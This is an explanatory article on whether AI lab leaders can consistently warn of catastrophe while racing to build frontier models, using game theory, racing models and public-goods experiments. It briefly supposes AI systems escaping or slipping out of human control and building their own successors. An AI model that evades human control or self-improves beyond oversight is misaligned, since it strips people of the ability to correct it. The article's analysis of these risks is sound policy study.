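# The collective-action defense of AI leaders who warn of catastrophe while racing to build

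## The argument that a lab may keep building while wanting everyone to slow down

The collective-action defense is an argument that heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, give for building a technology they call dangerous. They say, roughly, that competition traps them because their rivals would carry on if they stopped alone, and that they would slow down if their rivals did too. The dangers they have in mind include AI-assisted bioterrorism, large-scale cyberattacks, and humans losing control of AI systems.

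Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Greg Brockman and others, and now runs it. Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman heads AI at Microsoft, and Elon Musk leads xAI. Around November 30, 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Amodei, Altman, Brockman, Hassabis and Suleyman publicly asked for some kind of limit on the industry, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story.

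### The accusation

Most criticism of the AI leaders comes down to the claim that a person who thinks a technology may kill people should not build it. Umoh (2026) wrote in Fortune under the headline "AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous. They're also trying to win it." Quartz observed that when Amodei writes of the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap, he is describing a gold rush that he helps lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race.

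A 10 percent chance of disaster would be enough to support the accusation. Aaron Scher told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher in one survey saw about that chance of the technology killing everyone. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) with current methods.

The charge of building what one fears applies only to people who believe in the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overrate the risk of an AI takeover and worries more about a few companies controlling AI. He may be wrong, but the charge doesn't apply to him. Amodei and Altman have warned of catastrophe, so they need a different reply.

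### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Their reply borrows from economics the idea of a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. The slides of *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* reproduce an example by the writer Scott Alexander, who illustrated the problem with a lake.

A thousand fish farms share a lake. If the lake were clean, each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1. When all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that catches one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, each clears $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he saves $300, loses $1 to the dirtier water, and clears $999 while the others make $699. His neighbors do the same. Once everyone is polluting,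 a farmer who installs the only filter pays $300, gets back $1 from cleaner water, and ends the month with a $299 loss. Every farmer would vote for a rule that made all thousand filter, but none gains by filtering without one.

A multipolar trap is a collective-action problem among many competitors, in which those who show restraint lose ground to those who do not. The idea comes from Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), a reflection on the monstrous god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* says the essay describes many such traps as races to the bottom. In the lake example, the trap also eliminates the farms that show restraint. Farms with filters earn less, so they expand less and eventually sell to a neighbor who doesn't filter. Only farmers who gave up filtering remain, none of them is ahead of the others, and the water is foul. This can happen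 even if nearly everyone started out wanting a clean lake.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behavior, and that people who are merely 95 percent selfish could often do better. So it matters how people in a trap actually behave, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, says that every week an AI company holds a model back, its rivals can release a better one and win over customers, investors and researchers. The companies may all agree that slowing down would be safer, but none wants to do it first. She notes that OpenAI made allowance for this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, when it said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

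Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Today a lab that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival had fully automated its research, Rodriguez argues, a one-month pause could put the lab behind by several months' worth of progress, though she adds that nobody knows what would happen.

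The lake analogy is a loose fit in one respect. One farm among a thousand is powerless because it is small, but the frontier has only a handful of labs, and none of them is small. The AI leaders claim instead that they are replaceable, because if one lab withdrew, others would soon build the same models. A farmer's filter permanently removes his own dirt, even if it is only a dollar's worth, whereas on the leaders' account a lab's withdrawal would at most cause a short delay.

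### Four premises and a moral step

Put as strongly as possible, the defense has four premises.

The futility premise is the claim that one lab would not reduce the danger by stopping alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He also argued that if all the companies in democracies stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them otherwise. Ending the race between companies would therefore still leave the race between states.

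The influence premise is that a careful lab at the frontier lowers the total risk. It is the most ambitious of the four premises, and Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the odds of a good outcome depend on how people build AI, and are not fixed like those of a dice roll. A lab that builds well can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract talented people with responsible practices until rivals match them, and give the public better information about risks. He calls this a "race to the top". As an example, he says that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

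Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best from the front, and that being at the front speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top, which is a poor trade for anyone who thinks that even Anthropic's standards fall far short.

The futility argument, if true, means that a lab does no extra harm by continuing, while the influence argument means that it would do harm by leaving. The two are in some tension, because a lab that claims to strongly influence its rivals' safety practices has to explain why it would have no influence on their speed. One possible answer is that adopting a safety practice may be easy for a rival and may even help it recruit, while matching a halt would mean giving up its lead.

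The preference premise is the claim that the leader would rather everyone slowed or stopped. Without that preference, the leader is not trapped in the race. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing the technology "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, as quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Lawfare reported that, in the same essay, the company also said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

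The effort premise is that the leader does what he or she can to bring about that joint outcome. Amodei says that Anthropic has pushed hard for regulation and for controls on chip exports, and that US policymakers largely turned both down. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered one such push in June. The premise matters because preferring a clean lake is easy. A farmer who says he would welcome a filter rule but skips the meeting where the others could adopt one has a weaker excuse than a farmer who organized it.

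Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion "so we may continue" follows only if we add a moral principle. The principle would be roughly that a person may take part in a dangerous activity if refusing would make nobody safer, taking part makes the activity less dangerous, and the person is honestly trying to end it. Intuitions about this principle conflict. Few people would excuse a getaway driver because the gang would otherwise have found a more reckless one. It seems much easier to defend a doctor who works in a brutal prison because the inmates would otherwise get a worse doctor, and who petitions for the prison to close. Much of the dispute is over whether a lab leader is more like the driver or the doctor.

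### Rational, excusable, consistent

Arguments over the defense often run three questions together.

One question is whether it is rational for a lab to keep building, meaning that it serves the lab's own aims given what it expects other labs to do. The answer depends partly on whether the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, or an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same.

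Even if continuing is rational, it may not be morally excusable. The farmer who switches off his filter may be acting rationally, but his neighbors may still blame him for the state of the water. Conversely, a lab could make a bad bet for decent reasons.

Another question is whether the leaders' conduct fits their words. A farmer who runs no filter while campaigning for a rule that would make filters compulsory is not a hypocrite, because he says he will filter when everyone must. He would be a hypocrite if he also paid a lobbyist to kill the rule. But a sincere leader can still do something inexcusable, and an argument can be sound even if a hypocrite makes it.

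### What the leaders say they want

"Slowing down" covers several different proposals, and a leader who supports one may oppose another.

Stopping means giving up on building more powerful AI, or at least AI beyond some level. A bill from Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders would put a version of this into law by permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A pause halts the training of more capable models, but as Rodriguez points out, people could go on using today's chatbots exactly as they do now. A unilateral pause comes without any promise from rivals, while a conditional pause starts, or continues, only if named others also pause.

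Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that this does not mean halting model training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains one form of pacing, a checkpoint where the developer of a model that has reached a set level of capability must show evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

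The weakest position is to want the option to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Anthropic's June essay, where the company argues that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. A company that wants this option need not change anything until it exists. Anthropic did promise research on the systems that would let labs check one another, in a passage that Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reprints with some sarcasm.

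The other leaders fall at different points in this range. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Business Times reported in *'Beyond our control'*. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on keeping humans in control, and Suleyman says there is no way forward without regulation. Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", which commits him to very little. Reports differ on whether Google DeepMind endorsed slowing down that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest labs as endorsing a slower pace, while Outlook India reported that DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown.

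Because of these differences, the premise that a lab would prefer a general slowdown means something different in each case. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he does not claim to prefer a general halt, and critics who accuse him of failing to pursue one are judging him by a position that others hold. But five months earlier, Anthropic had said that it expected to pause temporarily if the other labs verifiably did. The two statements may be compatible if he meant to reject only an open-ended pause, but he did not make that distinction in the sentence itself. His preference also depends on timing. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

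Most of these proposals would need binding coordination to work, meaning a law, treaty or enforceable contract that limits all competitors and penalizes breach. In the lake example, each farmer would gain $299 a month by breaking a pact that had no penalties. The accord that the labs signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 was voluntary, so it doesn't count as binding coordination.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

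Public statements are the most plentiful evidence that a leader wants everyone to slow down, and the easiest to produce. Actions that set the leader's own company back are stronger evidence. Amodei cites Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training for its next model, which he calls very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Support for regulation is harder to interpret, because rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A leader who wants to end the race and one who wants fewer competitors could lobby the same way, so distinguishing them requires looking at the details of particular bills.

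| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Futility | Game theory; how fast rivals would fill the gap; what they did when one lab held back |
| Influence | Whether rivals copied a careful lab's safety practices, and whether they also sped up to keep pace with it |
| Preference | Public statements over time; experiments on people who promise to cooperate if others do; what leaders did once their rivals agreed to slow |
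| Effort | Bills that the companies supported or fought; revenue or lead that they gave up; what antitrust law and verification allow them to agree on; earlier industries that asked for limits on themselves |
| The moral step | Moral philosophy on replaceability, complicity, fair shares and imposing risk on others |

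## Game theory: when racing is rational and when it is not

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, and Newsweek looked into why professionals still played without helmets. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it "because the other guys don't" wear them. If the league required helmets, he said, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with that story and studies yes-or-no choices in which each person's result depends on what the others choose.

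A hockey player can consistently play without a helmet and want a rule requiring one. Bareheaded players may see and hear slightly better, which helps their team win, but if everyone goes bareheaded, the advantage cancels out and only the extra injuries remain. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who choose to skate bareheaded almost always vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. The columnist concluded that the rules people support may reveal more about what they value than their individual choices do. By the same reasoning, a lab's racing doesn't prove that its leader wants a race.

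But an interview is weaker evidence than a secret ballot, because it commits nobody to anything. After seeing Green's injury, another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said. Schelling pointed out that viewers of a Boston television channel knew Awrey wore none.

Schelling also noticed that a rule changes how a choice looks. The Chicago hockey star Bobby Hull said players went without helmets out of vanity. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might think a lab that slowed down on its own was failing, but they would not think that of a lab that slowed down to obey a law.

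### Two payoff tables

The unnamed player's remark leaves open whether he would wear a helmet if everyone else did and the league still had no rule. He might join them, or he might prefer to be the only player without one. The same uncertainty applies to the AI leaders, and two small tables show why it matters.

Suppose a frontier lab can either pace or race, and scores each outcome by how much it likes it. To keep things simple, one racing rival hurts a pacing lab as much as four would. In an assurance game, the scores might be:

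| Assurance game | All rivals pace | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that all the rivals pace. Pacing then earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/2, so pacing is the better choice if the lab thinks it more likely than not that all its rivals will pace. If there are four rivals and each decides independently, the lab has to be about 84% sure that each one will pace, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about a half. But labs watch one another, so their decisions are probably not independent. If all four would follow the same public signal, the lab would need only 50% confidence in that signal.

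Now change one number. If racing while the others pace is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | All rivals pace | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 5 | 1 |

Racing now earns a lab 1 + 4*p*, which is always one point more than pacing, whatever the lab believes about its rivals. Every lab still prefers joint pacing, which earns each of them 4 points, to joint racing, which earns each of them 1.

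A leader who says "I would slow if they did" is claiming to have the payoffs of the assurance game. In that game, verified trust may be enough, since no lab gains by leaving once the others are pacing. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, verification alone achieves nothing, because a lab that knows its rivals are pacing will race and get the payoff of 5. The labs will keep pacing only if racing carries a penalty of more than one point. Schelling drew much the same distinction between outcomes that hold once everyone expects them and outcomes that require coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

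A leader in a prisoner's dilemma can still sincerely ask for a law, because a law that binds everybody raises his score from 1 to 4. But without a law, he can't sincerely promise to slow down if his rivals do. Anthropic's June 2026 statement about matching a verified slowdown was such a promise, and it makes sense only if the company's payoffs are those of an assurance game or if the game repeats.

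Restraint can also benefit a group when some rivals don't join. Schelling used the letter *k* for the size of the smallest group that comes out ahead by cooperating even if nobody else does. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse can benefit despite a few free riders, but whalers who limit their own catch don't come out ahead if enough other ships keep hunting without limit. When AI leaders say that a slowdown among American companies would only hand the lead to China, they are assuming that AI is like whaling and that American companies alone are too small a group to benefit from restraint.

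*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that competition could create a collective-action problem over responsible development, and used five factors to look for strategies that would help companies cooperate. The assurance table also has five quantities that somebody could try to change: the four scores and the lab's trust in its rivals. Audits could raise trust, and a fine would lower the reward for racing alone. Customers and governments could raise the score for pacing alone by continuing to buy from a lab that holds back. If they raised it from 0 to 0.5, the required chance would fall from a half to a third, or about 76% trust in each of four rivals.

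### Where the danger enters

Danger is the most obvious reason why racing alone might be worth 3 rather than 5. A lab that races while everyone else paces gets the market to itself, but it also creates a risk of disaster that would otherwise not exist. If winning alone is worth 5 and a disaster is worth 0, racing alone is worth less than joint pacing only when the chance of disaster exceeds 20%. That threshold drops to 4% if the lab scores disaster at −20 because it counts the people who would die as well as its lost profits.

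A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could therefore have either kind of payoff. If he counts only his company's losses, he is in a prisoner's dilemma. If he gives much weight to everyone else's losses, he should prefer joint pacing even to a guaranteed head start, unless he thinks his lab's racing is far safer than average.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dangers turn a race between countries to build superintelligence into a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. The game has two Nash equilibria, both countries cooperating and both defecting, in which neither gains by changing only its own choice. They add that their analysis holds even if the preference for cooperating is mild. The equilibria do remain the same, but cooperating then requires a great deal of trust. If racing alone were worth 3.9 instead of 3, pacing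 would be the better choice only when the chance that all rivals pace reached 91%, which with four independent rivals means being about 98% sure of each.

The danger is a much weaker reason to hold back when somebody else is racing anyway. A catastrophe that would hit every lab alike can be represented by subtracting 10 points from both scores in the right-hand column of the assurance table. They become −10 for pacing and −9 for racing, still one point apart, so the 50% threshold doesn't move. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for a race to artificial general intelligence, where a catastrophe that all the competitors share cancels out of the conditions that determine when they move. A risk that fell only on careless developers would not cancel. The repeated race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has this kind of risk, because unsafe development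 is advantageous in every round but can wipe out the company's own winnings at the end.

The cancellation is the futility premise in mathematical form, and it holds only if one more racing lab adds nothing to the danger. If the risk added by that lab's racing lowers its own payoff by more than one point, pacing is the better choice even while the others race. So a leader who relies on the futility premise has to believe that his company, one of a handful at the frontier, barely affects the total danger.

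Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mapped how the game changes with the cost of losing control. Two states each choose between a full pause and racing with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and one may be ahead of the other. Each state pauses regardless of what the other does if the perceived cost is high enough, and both race if it is low. At costs in between, the states may face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for coming first makes a pause easier to sustain.

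In a preprint's model of competition between states, racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level. That is bad news for the frontier labs if the result carries over to companies. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, all seven write that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium, and they place their hopes in growing fear of the technology.

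### When the labs meet again

Frontier labs release models every few months, so rivals can respond when one lab starts racing. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats, and each lab paces until somebody races, then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The first lab to race gets 5 points instead of 4 in that round, but 1 instead of 4 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it, the later losses add up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which at least cancels the one-point gain when *d* is 1/4 or more. That threshold is low, even allowing for some chance that the game ends early.

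Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma much more like an assurance game. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, since a lab that expects everyone else to race forever should still race.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when labs can race undetected. If rivals need two rounds to notice that a lab has started racing, the lab collects the 5 twice, and the weight it must place on the future for cooperation to hold rises from 1/4 to 1/2. With four rounds of secrecy, the required weight is about 0.71. Cooperation is harder still when the race has one final winner, because the winner need not fear retaliation. Suppose a single round of racing alone could give a lab a permanent lead, after which it earns 5 in every round. If the chance of this is 50%, the required weight is at least 1/2, and at 75% or above, no weight below 1 is enough. If labs expect recursive self-improvement to make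 a small lead decisive, they have good reason to doubt one another's promises as that point approaches.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) develops a much richer version, with Amodei's call for pacing in mind. At each moment, two firms choose a speed, from a complete halt to flat-out racing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and may grow more likely the further past it the firm gets. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, which are all they care about.

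The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate of disaster that the firms would face if they both raced from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain permanent joint pacing.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

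Here *g* is the speed at which safety advances, with flat-out racing set at 1, while *α* measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leading firm whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is about 1.5%, but that is enough to make the firm race, even though both firms would be better off pacing together.

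The high-hazard result is a problem for anyone who describes the danger as very large and blames competition for racing. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a purely self-interested leading firm gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops. A defender could reply that a result for two firms may not hold for five, and that even in the model, a firm already far beyond the safety threshold may still race because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. But Fudenberg and Koh note that concern for anyone outside the company would strengthen the case for pacing.

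Their model also bears on whether it is futile for one lab to pause alone. The danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a pause by a lab that is behind does nothing to reduce it. A pause by the leader reduces the danger until another lab catches up, so a lab three months ahead could reduce it for up to three months.

When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, and the hazard is moderate, joint pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Otherwise a firm can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by embedding outside evaluators in the labs. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and firms facing a high risk relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals do. Poor monitoring turns that game into a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will quit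 first.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety labs would sacrifice to win, whereas the models discussed so far cover whether they race.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster, so a level of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

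When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, and enmity makes winning more valuable. This also raises the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, but that matters less when there are many teams, because each team's chance of winning is only 1 in *n*.

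When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

A person who thinks disaster means human extinction should presumably regard almost any rival's success as far better than disaster, which puts enmity (*e*) close to 0. With *µ* at 1, five teams take full precautions once *e* falls to 0.2. On this model, leaders who really think extinction is far worse than losing the race would have little reason to cut corners. They would have more reason if they thought a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, and leaders who warn about authoritarian governments getting the technology first come close to saying so.

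More information increases the risk in this model. With two teams and the same values of 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when each team learns its own capability, because teams that know they are weak take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to hurry, but they cannot reward the rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up.

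### Whether a careful lab lowers the risk

The influence premise requires a different calculation because it depends on labs being different. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if a careful lab wins the race and 20% if a rival does, and that the careful lab wins half the time. The overall risk is then 15%, compared with 20% if the careful lab had stayed out.

But the careful lab may make the race more dangerous, for example by attracting investment or scaring rivals into releasing earlier. If its presence adds 5 percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, the figures become 15% and 25%, which average 20%, and the benefit is gone. So the lab helps only if it raises the risk by less than 5 points.

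In general, the break-even point is the lab's chance of winning multiplied by the gap in risk between it and its rivals. If the gap is 10 percentage points and the lab has a 25% chance of winning, the break-even point is 2.5 points. If the lab has a 50% chance of winning but its true risk is 16% rather than 10%, the break-even point is 2 points. If the race to the top brought rivals' risk down from 20% to 18% through the lab's example, the break-even point would rise from 5 points to 6.

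*Racing to the Precipice* gives some idea of how much an extra competitor could matter. If *µ* is set so that four teams with full enmity and no information face a 20% risk, a fifth team raises the risk to 36%. That 16-point increase is more than three times the 5-point allowance, though the comparison is rough because the fifth team is no more careful than the rest. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. More recent work is less favorable to adding competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

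A defender can reply that a careful lab's departure wouldn't leave fewer competitors, because its staff and investors would go to rivals or start another company. That may well be right, and if it is, the lab adds little to the danger. But this is an empirical claim about how quickly others would fill the gap, and nobody can measure the risks in this calculation to within a few percentage points.

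### The payoffs that nobody has observed

We can't tell which table describes the real labs from the fact that they are all racing, because joint racing is an equilibrium in both. A leader's statement that he would slow down if the others did doesn't settle it either. In both tables a lab is better off when its rivals pace, so even a leader in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to make that promise, in the hope that another lab slows down first. Experiments can show how people play once researchers have fixed the payoffs, but not what the payoffs are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

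Some people think the reward for breaking a pause would be enormous. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal forum discussion, a contributor to Anima Labs who writes as antra argues that AI differs from weapons of mass destruction because it remains useful in secret. A country has to reveal a bomb to benefit much from it, while a hidden AI system can keep earning money or giving good advice. That would put the labs firmly in a prisoner's dilemma, but antra doesn't estimate the size of the reward.

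A leader's payoffs may also differ from his company's. He might want to slow down if his rivals did, in order to save lives, but be unable to because the board puts investors' returns first. A lab's payoffs could also depend on the rival. It might be willing to match a slowdown by other American labs, whose progress it can check, but not one by Chinese labs, because it cannot check their progress or because it fears their victory almost as much as a disaster.

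## Experiments: whether people who promise to cooperate if others do keep the promise

Economists call people conditional cooperators if they give more to a joint effort when others do. An AI leader who says he would slow down if his rivals did is claiming to be one. Experimenters can count how many people behave this way when money is at stake, and how many only say they will.

### Half gave more when others did

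Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 Zurich undergraduates into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the giver lost 0.6 of a token while the other three gained 1.2 between them. In money terms, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each student would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20 if everyone gave everything, but each would do better by keeping their own tokens.

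The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. In every group, the experimenters rolled a die to pick one member and set that member's contribution from the table, so the answers could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen of them, about 30%, gave nothing however much the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. A lab leader like these six would join a mild slowdown but take advantage of a deep one.

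So the preference that AI leaders profess is common, even when people would earn more by defecting. But most of the conditional cooperators planned to give somewhat less than the others gave. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and about 12% of the group's table entries were higher than what the others gave.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this mixture of people explains why cooperation declines in almost all experiments that repeat such a game. Suppose three members of a group each give what the other members gave on average in the last round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens each, they give 8 in the second round, about 5.3 in the third, and less than 2 by the sixth, because the one free rider keeps lowering the average they match.

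If five lab leaders were drawn at random from these students, the chance that none was a free rider would be about 17%. Lab leaders aren't a random draw, and 44 students give only a rough idea of the proportions. Still, a slowdown could break down even if a leader sincerely intended to match his rivals.

### When the risk is high enough

AI leaders talk about avoiding a disaster, which is a different problem from sharing the proceeds of a project. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them pay into a common account over ten rounds. If a group collected less than €120, its members faced a probability, which they knew in advance, of losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%,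 one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

The failures at 10% are easy to understand, because paying a fair share of €20 left a player with €20 for certain, while a player in a group that paid nothing would keep €36 on average. At 90%, that average fell to €4, so paying was clearly worthwhile for the group, yet half of the groups fell short, most of them narrowly.

We can't conclude from this experiment that people ignore a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI. A player could lose at most €40, and preventing the loss cost him half of that. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a pause would mean a few years' delay, faces a ratio of danger to sacrifice much more like that of the 90% groups.

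### Pledges and payments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make promises to each other, which Milinski's players could not do. Their players were 400 students in Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, everyone lost about €15.

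Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Some knew that the loss would be €15, and others only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew exactly | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group pledge (chips) | Average group purchase (chips) | Players who gave less than they pledged |
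|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 | 2% |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 | 2% |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 | 82% |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 | 75% |

Cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the point at which the catastrophe would begin. These groups pledged slightly more than the others but contributed about half of what they had promised. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe made almost no difference.

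The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, the players are in an assurance game. If the other nine have bought 135 chips, the last player's 15 chips cost him €6 and save him €15, so he has good reason to keep his word and the others can expect him to.

If the threshold is unknown and the group has used up its 100 cheap chips, one more chip costs its buyer €1. It lowers the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and pays each player another €0.05. The buyer therefore gets back €0.20, while the group as a whole gets €2. As with the filters on the lake, all the players would be better off if everyone bought, but each loses money on the chips he buys himself.

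Players seem to have understood this. In the groups with an unknown threshold, many said afterwards that they had made their proposals to be realistic or to get others to contribute. Most players in every version said they did not feel betrayed, which suggests that few had relied on the pledges that were broken.

Even under the successful arrangement, two of the groups that knew everything failed, each because one of its ten members bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged.

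### Nobody knows where the dangerous level is

AI is much closer to the version with an unknown threshold. Researchers disagree about whether the next generation of models could escape human control, or a later one, or none built with current methods. A lab that trains a somewhat more capable model adds a little to everyone's risk and keeps most of the profit. If the labs behave as the participants in Magdeburg did, they will announce ambitious goals, promise somewhat less and do less than they promised.

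Further warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be may therefore also achieve less than research on where the danger starts. Such research would only have to narrow the range of possible thresholds. With Barrett and Dannenberg's prices, a player gains by buying the last expensive chip if that range is less than about 16 chips wide. In their experiment it was 100 chips wide.

But by the same arithmetic, buying would still have paid with the full 100-chip range if the loss had been about €95 instead of €15. So a leader can't easily say both that the stakes are enormous and that uncertainty about the threshold leaves him no choice.

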